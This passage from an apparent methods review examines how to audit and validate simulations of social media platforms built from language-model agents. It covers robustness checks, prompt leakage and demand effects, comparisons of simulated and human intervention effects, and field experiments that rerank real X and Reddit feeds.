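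Larooij and Törnberg repeated their baseline with two other models, but this does not test a claim about the difference between two feeds. Ye and colleagues changed their verdict on their own echo chamber from scope-limited in May to inconclusive in October, because changes in the strength of clustering did not show whether clustering crossed any specified threshold.

For a causal claim, the audit has to test the effect of the platform change, not just the level of the outcome. Suppose prose personas lower the E–I index by 0.2 under both an ordinary feed and a bridging feed. The level of the index has changed, but the effect of bridging has not. Testing whether persona format changes the effect takes four sets of runs, one for each combination of feed and format. The standard error of the difference between two effects is √2 times that of a single effect, or about 0.021 with 30 runs per set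 and the standard deviation from Larooij and Törnberg's baseline. The audit would then have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the effect only if the change was about 0.06 or larger, which is more than half of the 0.10 effect they found for bridging.

Robustness is better tested by setting a tolerance in advance and checking that the whole confidence interval for the change falls inside it, because a non-significant change is not evidence of robustness. With a tolerance of 0.03, assortativity in the October experiment is robust to feed size for GPT-5.2 (−0.018 to 0.021). The result for DeepSeek V4 Flash is inconclusive because its interval (−0.024 to 0.041) extends beyond the tolerance. Neither change is significant.

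### How published simulations measure up

*The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audited 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. PIMMUR is formed from the initials of six principles. The last column of the table gives the share of studies that met each principle, excluding studies that reported too little to judge.

| Principle | Requirement | Example of a violation | Studies that met it |
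|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | Agents have different names but no other traits | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | The prompt says that ten others chose A, but the researchers invented those choices | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents retain earlier events | Each agent rephrases a message once and keeps no record | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions do not dictate the result | The prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias | 46.7% |
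| Unawareness | Agents cannot identify the aim of the study | The prompt closely follows a famous experiment | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with human data | Researchers compare it only with a mathematical model | 36.1% |

Of all the studies, 91.1% broke at least one principle and 2.4% met all six. Zhou and colleagues regard the compliance rates as upper bounds because teams that don't report their prompts may be less likely to comply.

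Some of the judgements are uncertain. Six language models assessed whether each study's instructions were neutral, and the share they accepted ranged from 28% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 73% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Their agreement with human reviewers averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the models often objected to ordinary personality traits. Still, instructions that aren't neutral are a real problem. For example, Törnberg and colleagues instructed agents to reply to messages that provoke an emotional reaction.

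### Five findings under stricter conditions

Zhou and colleagues reproduced five simulations and changed the parts that broke their principles, because a simulation can break a principle and still produce a correct finding.

| Finding | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents come to believe fake news | Removed the instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers at the end fell from 56% to 33% |
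| Friendships among three agents become balanced | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading them in the prompt | Balanced outcomes fell from 61% to 34% |
| A message keeps its meaning along a chain of 15 agents | Removed the words "as accurately as possible" | The meaning decayed faster |
| Agents follow the majority | Agents talked with their peers instead of reading a list of answers | Agents changed their answers less often |
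| Well-connected agents attract more friends | Hid the number of friends and let agents talk first | The pattern survived |

Zhou and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that such phenomena often vanish or reverse. A third of the agents still believed the fake news without the instruction, and the network pattern persisted. The message chain comes closest to a reversal, since its rate of meaning decay did not differ significantly from that of chains with instructions to be *inaccurate*.

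The fake news and message experiments isolate their cause well because the researchers removed one instruction. The friendship experiment is harder to interpret. It tested *balance theory*, which predicts, for example, that two people with a common enemy will become friends. Changes meant to hide the study's aim cut the share of balanced outcomes by 26 percentage points, but they also removed information. An agent that hasn't worked out that two others are enemies has no reason to take sides, whether or not it recognises the theory. The new version also used software to classify relationships from free text, while the original asked for a positive or negative answer.

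Four of the reproductions used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or Llama 3, so the effects may differ with current models.

### Whether recognising an experiment changes the result

Language models learn from text that includes famous experiments and their results, so an agent may reproduce a published result because it was in the training data, a problem known as *leakage*. An agent may also infer what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly, similar to a demand effect in human participants. In both cases, the simulation could appear to confirm a theory without providing new evidence for it.

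When Zhou and colleagues gave six recent models the instructions from each study, the models identified its aim in 65.2% of cases, and in 63.1% for simulations of polarisation and echo chambers. In a pilot review, older models identified the aim in 50.8% of cases, and Zhou and colleagues infer that the problem grows as models improve. This is plausible, but the pilot covered a different set of only 39 papers, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

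The question was also leading, because it asked whether the instructions replicated a social experiment and told the model to name the phenomenon "that the user is studying on you". Agents in an ordinary run get no such hint, so the test measures whether a model can name the aim when asked, but not whether it does so unprompted or behaves differently as a result. In the friendship experiment, agents frequently cited balance theory in their reasoning, which is some evidence of unprompted recognition, but they might have made the same choices without citing it.

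In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) criticised a simulation in which agents settled on shared conventions. They tested whether models could identify the coordination game behind it and predict that the agents would converge. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that a model can recognise a game and still follow the prompt literally. It also cites a collective bias that appeared with Llama 3.1 but not uniformly with other models, which is hard to explain as memory of a known result.

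A model may reproduce the direction of a published result but not its size. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of simulated asset markets, gave several models the instructions from a laboratory experiment on price bubbles. Models including o3 and GPT-5 Mini named the original paper and, in at least some attempts, its main findings. But their estimates of the bubble's peak were generally between 100 and 300, when the true figure was near 1,000. If this pattern is common, leakage threatens the claim that an effect exists more than it threatens an estimate of the effect's size.

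The most direct test is to randomise what agents know about the study. In 41,904 trials based on classic psychology experiments, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Researchers could go further by telling agents in half the runs to expect one result and those in the other half to expect the opposite. If the outcome follows the stated expectation, the simulation is vulnerable to demand effects.

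Agents that recognise the experiment are probably less of a problem when it compares feed algorithms. An agent may guess that it is in a study of echo chambers, but it usually can't tell from five posts whether the software chose them by date or popularity. Its guess would then affect both conditions, and much of the error might cancel out. Text treatments, such as a warning label or an appeal to be curious, are more vulnerable to this problem because the agent reads the treatment itself.

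### Is an audit worth the cost?

One objection is that every method is sensitive to its settings. Survey answers depend on question wording, and conventional simulations depend on their starting values. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have routine checks for this problem. In a *multiverse analysis*, for example, researchers repeat an analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices. Simulations with language models need something similar because their prompts can be written in so many ways that look equivalent to a person.

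Others object that agents are not people, so even a robust result can only suggest a hypothesis. Ye and colleagues point out that researchers already use such simulations to test policies, and argue that results that survive an audit deserve more weight than those that don't. Such results do deserve more weight, but an error shared by every model would also survive an audit, so an audit cannot replace a comparison with people.

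The number of runs required is a more practical concern. TRAILS has 13 kinds of setting. With two options for each, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, and running two feeds 30 times each under every combination would take 491,520 runs per model. Changing one setting at a time requires only 14 configurations, or 840 runs, but misses problems that arise when two settings change together. Ye and colleagues recommend matching the number of checks to the claim, with a few for an exploratory result, more for a claim about a mechanism, and the most for policy advice. They also advise starting with the settings most closely tied to the proposed mechanism and reporting which ones remain untested.

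Drawing a random combination of settings for each matched pair of runs takes less computing. Sixty pairs would then estimate the average effect of a platform change across many settings, much as drawing posts at random from a large pool lets a scripted feed estimate an average effect across many posts. This gives less information about any single setting but keeps the conclusion from depending on one unusual configuration.

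### A practical checklist

For a claim about the effect of a platform change, a reasonable audit would include these steps:

- Run both versions of the platform with at least three models from different developers, and report the effect for each model separately.
- Write the personas as prose, as a list and as a table. Change the order of the instructions and of the action menu, and swap labels such as "Democrat" and "left".
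- Remove any sentence that tells agents to behave in the way the study is supposed to explain.
- Use about 30 seeds per condition, with the same seeds for both versions of the platform. Generate a new starting network for each seed.
- Vary homophily, hubs, the number of agents, feed size, memory and how often agents act. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) gives reasons to vary private channels and how much information agents can see as well.
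- Count unreadable answers in every condition, and check whether the conclusion changes when the software handles them differently.
- Tell agents to expect opposite results in different runs, especially if the treatment consists of words.
- Decide in advance how much the effect may change before the claim fails, and save every setting in a configuration file.

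## Checking simulated effects against effects on people

A robustness audit cannot reveal an error that all the models share, so researchers also need to compare simulations with people. They have checked whether agents' posts look human, whether patterns across the simulated platform match those on a live one, and whether an intervention has the same effect on agents as on people. A causal claim needs the third comparison, even if the simulation passes the first two.

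Suppose warning labels cut the share of people who pass on a false post from 20% to 12%, and two invented simulations try to reproduce this:

| | Without labels | With labels | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| Simulation A | 20% | 19% | −1 point |
| Simulation B | 35% | 27% | −8 points |

Researchers who have data only from a platform without labels would choose Simulation A, because they can check only how well each simulation matches ordinary behaviour. Simulation A matches it perfectly but misses almost all of the labels' effect, which Simulation B gets exactly right despite matching ordinary behaviour badly.

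### What simulation studies have checked

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 papers in which language model agents interact and are meant to represent people. They sorted the papers' checks into five kinds:

- People, or another language model, judge whether the agents seem human.
- Researchers look for a well-known social pattern, such as echo chambers.
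- Researchers compare the simulation with an earlier simulation.
- Researchers compare it with human data, such as real posts or the results of an earlier experiment.
- Researchers test its internal consistency, for example by changing its settings.

Fifteen of the 35 papers relied entirely on subjective checks, often of whether the agents were "believable". Some had a language model grade the realism of language model output, which Larooij and Törnberg call self-evidently problematic.

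One standard for these simulations is *operational validity*, meaning that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose, so a simulation can be valid for one question but not for another. A simulation meant to test feed algorithms must accurately reproduce when and how users react to one another. Many studies of simulated social media instead compared the style of agents' posts with that of real posts, which matters little unless the algorithm responds to style.

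### Whether the posts look human

Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, had a small Llama model imitate people who discuss politics on X. In one version, they put examples of a user's earlier replies in the prompt. In the other, they fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on real replies. They then compared its replies with what the users had actually written:

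| Measure | English, prompted | English, fine-tuned | German, prompted | German, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in word sequences (0 to 1) | 0.019 | 0.239 | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| Length relative to the real reply | 1.32 | 0.92 | 1.96 | 0.79 |
| Distance in meaning (lower is closer) | 2.01 | 1.43 | 3.86 | 2.89 |

Fine-tuning helped a great deal in English and much less in German. Münker and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is often not enough, and that researchers should run a simulation only in the setting where they validated it. The overlap measure is strict, because two sensible replies to the same post may share hardly any words, but the prompted replies were also the wrong length and further from the originals in meaning.

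Münker and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a user would reply to a post, which is closer to what an experiment on feeds needs. It was right 98% of the time in English and about 70% in German. But half of the test cases were replies, whereas people ignore most of what they see. If a user replies to one post in 100, then at the English error rates the model would predict about three replies per 100 posts, two of them false, and an agent built on it would reply about three times as often as the user does. They also counted every post without a reply as a decision not to answer, although the user may never have seen it.

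Adding detail to personas doesn't reliably make agents more realistic either. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small models up to eight traits of real American survey respondents, including age, religion and income. Overall, the personas didn't clearly improve how well the models matched the respondents' answers, and they made the match worse for some small subgroups. Larger models might use the traits better.

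### Whether the platform's patterns match

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* compares 30 simulated months of Voat's technology forum with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum. Voat was a Reddit-like site that has now closed.

| Measure | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Posts that start a thread | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
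| Average toxicity of posts that start a thread (0 to 1) | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Share of those posts from the most active 1% of users | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Pairs of users in contact who interacted more than once | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Share of the main network that belongs to its dense core | 19.6% | 5.1% |

The 99% confidence intervals overlap for the first two rows and for daily active users. These matches are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers had set the simulated population's growth, turnover and activity using other periods from the same forum. The matches mostly confirm that those settings worked. Similarly, 99.6% of simulated topics had a counterpart on Voat, but the researchers had given the agents interests in technology and a pool of links that Voat users had shared.

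The mismatches are more informative than the matches because nobody built them into the simulation. Agents started threads far too aggressively, and their comments were about 15% less toxic than real ones. Their lack of memory probably explains why so few pairs interacted repeatedly.

The study didn't test an intervention, but its figures show that a simulation can closely match a forum's total number of new threads and still be wrong about an intervention's effect. If the most active 1% of users were banned and nobody else posted more, the real forum would lose about 30% of its new threads and the simulated one about 5%, even though both started with nearly the same number.

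Researchers could adjust the settings until more rows matched. In a shorter test, giving agents neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47%. But many combinations of settings can produce the same average, and a new moderation rule may have different effects under different combinations.

### Whether more realistic answers mean more accurate effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured how realistic a set of simulated answers was and how accurately the same answers estimated treatment effects. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini, used each participant's profile to predict that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to do a task that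 funds tree planting.

The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to the human data, with an average error of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. Their error on the effects of the messages was about 9 points, twice the regressions' 4.4. Across countries, the realism of the models' answers was only very weakly correlated with the accuracy of their effects (0.10).

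Noise in the human results probably explains part of that weak correlation. With 62 countries and 12 groups, each group in a country has only about 80 people. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the observed effect in one country has a standard error of 25 × √(2/80), or about 4 points. Even a perfect forecast would then miss the observed effects by around 3 points on average. This noise makes it hard for any forecast to look accurate and pulls the correlation towards zero.

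Li and Ji found that a prompt that made simulated answers more realistic could also make the estimated effects less accurate, which noise can't explain. They chose prompts using only data from people who had received no message, as researchers must when the effect is still unknown. The prompt that gave the most realistic answers, which included answers from similar participants, made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8 points to 44. A prompt that made the model reason from values to beliefs to behaviour made the estimated effects more accurate in eight of nine combinations, although it didn't consistently make the answers more realistic.

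One reason may be that the models tie behaviour too closely to attitudes. The correlation between tree planting and belief in climate change was 0.11 among people and 0.39 among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, and the values prompt raised the latter to 0.75. This is a particular concern for social media experiments, which usually measure actions, such as sharing a post, rather than opinions.

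### A simulated news feed and a YouTube experiment

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) tried the third comparison on a simulated platform. They adapted OASIS to show 13,835 agents a feed of 40 real tweets at each of 20 steps. Each agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, had a name, age, gender and education level, and could like, comment on or repost a tweet or follow its author. They tested four treatments intended to increase engagement with reliable news.

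| Condition | Change to each feed | News engagements per step | News as a share of all engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts | Replace two random posts with news | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts | Replace four random posts with news | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Celebrity | Two news posts, shown under a celebrity's name | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Promotion | Two news posts, moved to first and third place | 1.618 | 40.8% |

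For comparison they used a field experiment by Yu and colleagues (2024), who had nudged YouTube's algorithm to recommend more news to real users. Because the studies added different amounts of news, Li and colleagues divided each effect by the added exposure:

| | Added share of news shown, in points | Added share of news in viewing or engagement, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube users | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
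| Agents, two news posts | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Agents, four news posts | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |

They describe the ratios as closely aligned, but even agents that clicked at random would have a ratio of about 1. If news makes up 6% of a feed and agents choose posts at random, about 6% of their engagement goes to news, so each extra percentage point of exposure adds about a point of engagement. The ratios should therefore be compared by how far they exceed 1, which is 0.36 for YouTube users and 0.33 and 0.11 for agents. The condition with four news posts is closest to the YouTube experiment in added exposure, but its excess of 0.11 is less than a third of that for YouTube users. The agreement in direction is also weak evidence, since random clicking would produce a positive effect too.

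The YouTube ratio is uncertain. Yu and colleagues put the added exposure at 8.73 points, which would make the ratio 1.87. Li and colleagues recalculated the ratio so that exposure and viewing covered the same users and days. This is sensible, but it changes the ratio by far more than the 0.03 difference between 1.36 and 1.33. The outcomes also differ, because people watched videos while agents mostly liked, reposted and commented. YouTube's recommendations also responded to what people watched, while the simulated feeds did not respond to what agents did.

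Li and colleagues also dropped agents that never acted, so the remaining groups are not strictly comparable. Of the 15,000 agents they generated, 2,447 remained in the control group and between 2,827 and 2,878 in each treatment group. If each group began with about 3,000, they dropped 18% of the control agents but only 4% to 6% of the others, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Dropping inactive agents makes little difference to the estimated effect on the number of news engagements. These agents engage with no news, so including them would lower the control average from 0.027 to about 0.022 and the average with two news posts from 0.227 to about 0.216. The difference would shrink only from 0.200 to 0.194. The ratios are harder to correct because a share of engagement can't be calculated for an agent that does nothing.

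The dropped agents' inactivity is also hard to explain. In the control group, the remaining agents engaged with 85% of the ordinary tweets shown first in a feed, so an agent that ignored 20 feeds in a row behaved very differently from the rest. A software fault may have caused this, or the agents may have seen their own recent inaction in their memory and continued it.

The large effect of promotion is probably due more to how language models respond to a post's position than to how they respond to news. In the control group, 70% of engagement went to the first three of 40 posts, which would have received 7.5% if engagement were spread evenly. Any tweet in first place received about one engagement per step, whether or not it was news. Moving two news posts to first and third place was therefore almost certain to produce a large effect. People also favour the top of a feed, but they don't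 read the feed as one block of text, which is how agents read it. Li and colleagues warn against taking the size of this effect literally, and suggest separating a post's rank in the feed from its place in the prompt. Researchers could do that by numbering the posts by rank and listing them in random order.

The agents read only existing tweets and couldn't write posts, so each was an independent unit, like the only participant on a scripted platform. This also suits the comparison with YouTube, where the treatment changed individual users' recommendations. But even a perfect match between the simulated effects and the effects on people would not validate a simulation in which agents argue with or imitate one another.

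### How well models predict other experiments

Other tests of simulated effects have used people who answer alone or in small groups, and the results are mixed. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate foreign-policy experiments. Their simulations reproduced the human conclusion in all three experiments on individuals and got the direction right in five of six group comparisons. Random guessing would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, and the six comparisons aren't independent, because they pair the same three scenarios with two kinds of group. The human study dates from 2022, so leakage may also have helped. Li and colleagues cite a more ambitious test, in which agents with personas replicated 76% of experimental findings in marketing research, though those findings had also already been published.

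Training on past experiments makes simulated answers more realistic. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies outside the training data, their best model's answers were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than before fine-tuning. This figure measures realism within each condition, which Li and Ji found to be a poor guide to effects.

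Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, report a clearer failure. They simulated two field trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. They fine-tuned four models on related studies, on a pilot containing 20% of the trial's own participants, or on both, then compared the predictions with participants the models had not seen. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor had raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points:

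| Forecast | Effect of the payment, in points | Typical error over five treatments, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on related studies | −5.0 to 45.1 | 8.0 to 19.1 |
| Models trained on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.0 |
| The pilot's own estimate, without a model | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| No effect from any treatment | 0 | 2.3 |

The models trained on the pilot predicted the effects no better than a forecast of no effect, even though they reproduced most vaccination rates to within sampling error and so would have passed a test of realism. They had copied the pilot, including its chance errors. In Ghana, where the prompt named each participant's village, they learned which pilot villages had high vaccination rates, which was of little use for predicting rates in other villages.

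The test has limited power because sampling error in the Swedish results could alone produce a typical error of up to 3.5 points. The models showed no advantage, but they may still have learned something about the effects. One model, Qwen3 32B, came within about 2 points in Ghana without the pilot, though its developers trained it after the trials were published.

Batistoni and colleagues also used the predictions to make estimates from human data more precise, as in statistical calibration. The largest gain was equivalent to 15% more participants, or about 250 people in Sweden. A regression on four survey questions about vaccines gave almost as large a gain. In Ghana, the predictions brought no detectable gain, whereas spreading the same number of participants over more villages would have cut the standard error by 31% to 41%. In an experiment on communities of users, adding communities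 may likewise improve precision more than adding simulated participants.

### Whether agents can stand in for participants

Anthis and colleagues (2025) take an optimistic position in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. The practical case for simulation is strong, since Li and colleagues compared four treatments in one environment without recruiting anyone. Models are also improving quickly, and most of the failures above involve small or old models.

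Critics would give simulations a much smaller role. Li and Ji see little support for using simulated answers in place of human data to estimate an effect. Until researchers have shown directly that simulations estimate effects accurately, Li and Ji would use them to generate hypotheses and choose which designs to test on people. Larooij and Törnberg doubt even some theoretical uses, because adding a language model removes the simplicity that makes traditional simulations useful as thought experiments.

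The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. Li and colleagues present their simulation as a tool for early testing, and Zhu and colleagues recommend theirs for choosing which treatments are worth testing on people. They still disagree, mostly about how much evidence should support a simulation before researchers use it to make that choice.

A simulation can reduce the number of human experiments needed to find useful changes to a platform, even if most of the changes it picks don't work. Suppose 4 of 20 possible changes would reduce hostility among people, and a simulation picks 3 of those 4, along with 4 of the 16 that don't work. Researchers then run 7 human experiments instead of 20 and find 3 useful changes, while 7 changes chosen at random would include 1.4 useful ones on average. If the simulation picked useful and useless changes at the same rate, it would do no better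 than random choice.

Researchers can't know which of these situations they are in if they test on people only the changes that did well in the simulation, because they would never discover a useful change that did badly in it. Testing a few randomly chosen changes that did badly would show how often such changes are useful.

### Registering the prediction before the human experiment

Most of these comparisons used existing human results, so researchers can adjust a simulation, or choose the measure of agreement, when they already know those results. Two researchers from the YouTube experiment also worked on Li and colleagues' simulation, so the team knew the result it was trying to match. Batistoni and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by registering their models, prompts and measures in advance, although both trials were already complete.

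Li and colleagues propose a stronger test, which is to generate the predictions first and run the human experiment afterwards. A good version would have these steps:

1. Choose several interventions whose effects on people are unknown, so that no model can have read the results.
2. Fix the model version, personas, prompts and software, then run the simulation.
3. Register the predicted size of each effect, with an interval, before recruiting anyone.
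4. Register rival forecasts as well, such as no effect, random clicking, a small human pilot and the guesses of experts.
5. Run the experiment on people, using the same feed and outcome measures.
6. Score every forecast by the same rule and publish the failures.

One simple score compares squared errors:

skill = 1 − (simulation's error)² / (rival forecast's error)²

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 means the simulation predicted as well as the rival forecast, and a negative score means it predicted worse. Suppose the simulation predicts that labels will cut sharing by 6 points, and they actually cut it by 8 points. Against a forecast of no effect, the skill is 1 − 2²/8² = 0.94. Against a pilot that predicted 7 points, it is 1 − 2²/1² = −3. Because the score depends so heavily on the rival, researchers should choose the rivals in advance.

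The human experiment must also be large enough to distinguish between the forecasts. If about 20% of people share a false post, an experiment needs roughly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of distinguishing an 8-point effect from none. Distinguishing an 8-point effect from a 5-point one takes about 2,800 per group. An experiment just large enough to show that labels work is too small to show that a simulation predicted their effect accurately.

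Confirming an obvious prediction gives little evidence that a simulation is accurate. Li and colleagues' simulation ranks promotion first by engagement, then four news posts, celebrity names and two news posts. A human experiment could confirm that order, but almost anyone would expect four news posts to attract more engagement than two, and promoted posts to attract more than the same posts placed at random.

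The celebrity result is a better candidate for testing on people. In the simulation, putting a celebrity's name on the same two news posts added 0.12 engagements per step, and Li and colleagues know of no comparable study with people. Researchers could run the test on an imitation feed, with half of the participants seeing each news post under the news organisation's name and half under a celebrity's. Participants might find it odd for a pop star to post about interest rates, and ignore the post or suspect a fake account.

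## Judging whether a result carries over to live platforms

Human participants on a mock platform decide for themselves what to share, but the setting is artificial. If warning labels on false posts cut sharing there by 8 percentage points, the same labels might cut it by 3 or 12 points on X. Researchers can look for likely biases in the mock platform and test the same change in settings closer to ordinary use.

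### How a mock platform differs from ordinary use

| Difference | Possible bias in the labels' effect | Design that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid volunteers | Too large if they read more carefully than most users; too small if they already distrust false posts | Measure news habits and past sharing, and compare effects across groups |
| Sessions of minutes | Too large if people learn to ignore labels; too small if trust in labels builds slowly | Run the study for weeks and estimate the effect for each week |
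| Strangers instead of friends | Too small if people mainly fear looking foolish to friends; too large if loyalty to a friend would outweigh a label | Recruit groups of friends, and randomise whether a post comes from one of them |
| No lasting reputation | Probably too small, because sharing a labelled post costs nothing | Randomise whether names and posting histories carry over to later sessions |
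| Novelty | Too large if a new label attracts unusual attention; too small if the unfamiliar site distracts from it | Give everyone several days on the site before any labels appear |
| Demand effects | Usually too large, because the label hints at what the researchers want | Tell random halves of the sample to expect opposite results |
| No competing apps | Too large or too small for total sharing, because nobody opens another app instead | Let people leave without losing pay, and count all their shares |

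An unfamiliar site may also make people more aware that researchers are watching them. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a guide to field experiments, mentions this problem, known as the Hawthorne effect. Awareness of being watched probably reduces the sharing of false posts in both groups. That could leave less false sharing for the labels to prevent and make their measured effect smaller, which is the opposite of the usual demand effect.

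The make-up of the sample is the easiest difference to correct. Suppose labels cut sharing by 10 points among people who follow politics closely and by 2 points among everyone else. If 80% of a paid sample follows politics closely, the average effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. If only 30% of the platform's users do, the average effect there is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points. Reweighting the sample in this way works only for traits that the researchers measured. It also assumes that volunteers who follow politics closely react like other people who do, which researchers cannot test with volunteers alone.

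The lack of competing apps is harder to correct. Suppose a user sees ten false posts a week and shares 20% of them without labels and 12% with labels. Sharing falls from 2 posts a week to 1.2. If the labels also annoy users into spending 25% less time on the app, and they see 25% fewer false posts as a result, it falls to 0.9. An experiment that pays everyone for a fixed 15-minute session on a mock platform can estimate the drop from 20% to 12%, but not the drop in time spent on the app.

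### Reranking people's own X feeds

Researchers can use a browser extension to test a new feed order on posts from participants' real feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). They wanted to know whether certain posts cause affective polarisation, which is hostility towards people in the other party.

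A language model scored every political post on eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as polarising. The extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed, sent it to the researchers' server for scoring and displayed the new order. This caused a delay of about three seconds in every condition. The extension left the order of all feeds unchanged for the first three days, then reranked the treated participants' feeds for seven days.

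The team ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. The figures below compare treated participants with controls, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Change to the feed | Moved polarising posts far down | Inserted polarising posts that matched the participant's politics |
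| Exposure to polarising posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the experiment (0 to 100) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| The same question within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, within the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, within the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

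The effects on warmth are small, and the intervals for the final survey almost reach zero. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the team had predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Demand effects are also less of a worry than on most mock platforms, because 74.2% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience. Researchers could not hide a warning label this way, because it only works if participants see it.

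The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment. A mood change measured at the end of a 15-minute session on a mock platform may likewise be real but disappear within days.

The study also provides one of the few comparisons between an artificial setting and a live one. Piccardi and colleagues report that their method of scoring posts had already reduced polarisation in a lab test, where participants read a fixed feed. The direction of the effect therefore carried over to X, but it is unclear whether the size did, because the two settings differed in their posts, participants and length of exposure.

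### What an extension cannot reach

The extension changed what participants read but not what anyone else wrote. If X itself moved polarising posts down for everybody, the people who wrote them would get fewer likes and might write differently. Piccardi and colleagues note in their guide that researchers can't use extensions for experiments that change the experience of whole groups of users together. Their experiment on X therefore estimated the local effect, which is the effect on one person whose friends keep their ordinary feeds.

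An extension also works only with the posts it can obtain. The platform has many candidate posts but sends the browser only a few, which it may have picked for engagement. The extension can easily move a post down, but it may have no suitable post to move up. To increase exposure, the team had to borrow posts from other participants' feeds, and people may read a post differently outside the feed it came from.

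The team also asked participants to use X in unusual ways, visiting it daily and only in a desktop browser. Most people use social media on their phones, where the extension doesn't run. The team admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, added news or replaced some political posts. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

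The long duration matters because users take time to adjust to a new algorithm, about three months according to industry experience cited by Stray and colleagues. A ten-day study may therefore capture a passing reaction, and a 15-minute session certainly could. They contrast their 1.5-point effect with an average of 5.4 points in a review of other attempts to reduce polarisation, most of which were single encounters. The interventions also differed, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison. Still, a large effect from a single session is likely to be smaller in daily use.

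Longer studies lose more participants. The sign-up survey received 16,823 responses and the last survey received 3,739. The main sample also excludes everyone who removed the extension within a week, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

The alternative rankings reduced average active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 on X. If a mock platform had produced the same result as Facebook, that result would have been wrong for X, so researchers need to name the service they expect a result to carry over to.

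### Changing posts inside Reddit

Reranking leaves researchers with little control over wording, because each participant has a different feed. *Outer Limits* gives them that control on the real Reddit site. Its browser extension loads an ordinary Reddit page, then replaces a chosen post's title, text, image, author, date, vote count and comments with the researchers' versions. It leaves the community's name, rules and sidebar unchanged.

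Nothing the participant does to the altered post reaches Reddit. When a participant clicks the upvote arrow, the extension stops the click before Reddit's code can respond, colours the arrow and records the vote on the researchers' server. It handles comments similarly. Participants may therefore expect a real audience, although nobody else sees what they do. That expectation is useful if fear of embarrassment affects sharing, but creating it is deception, and the participant's real reputation is never at risk.

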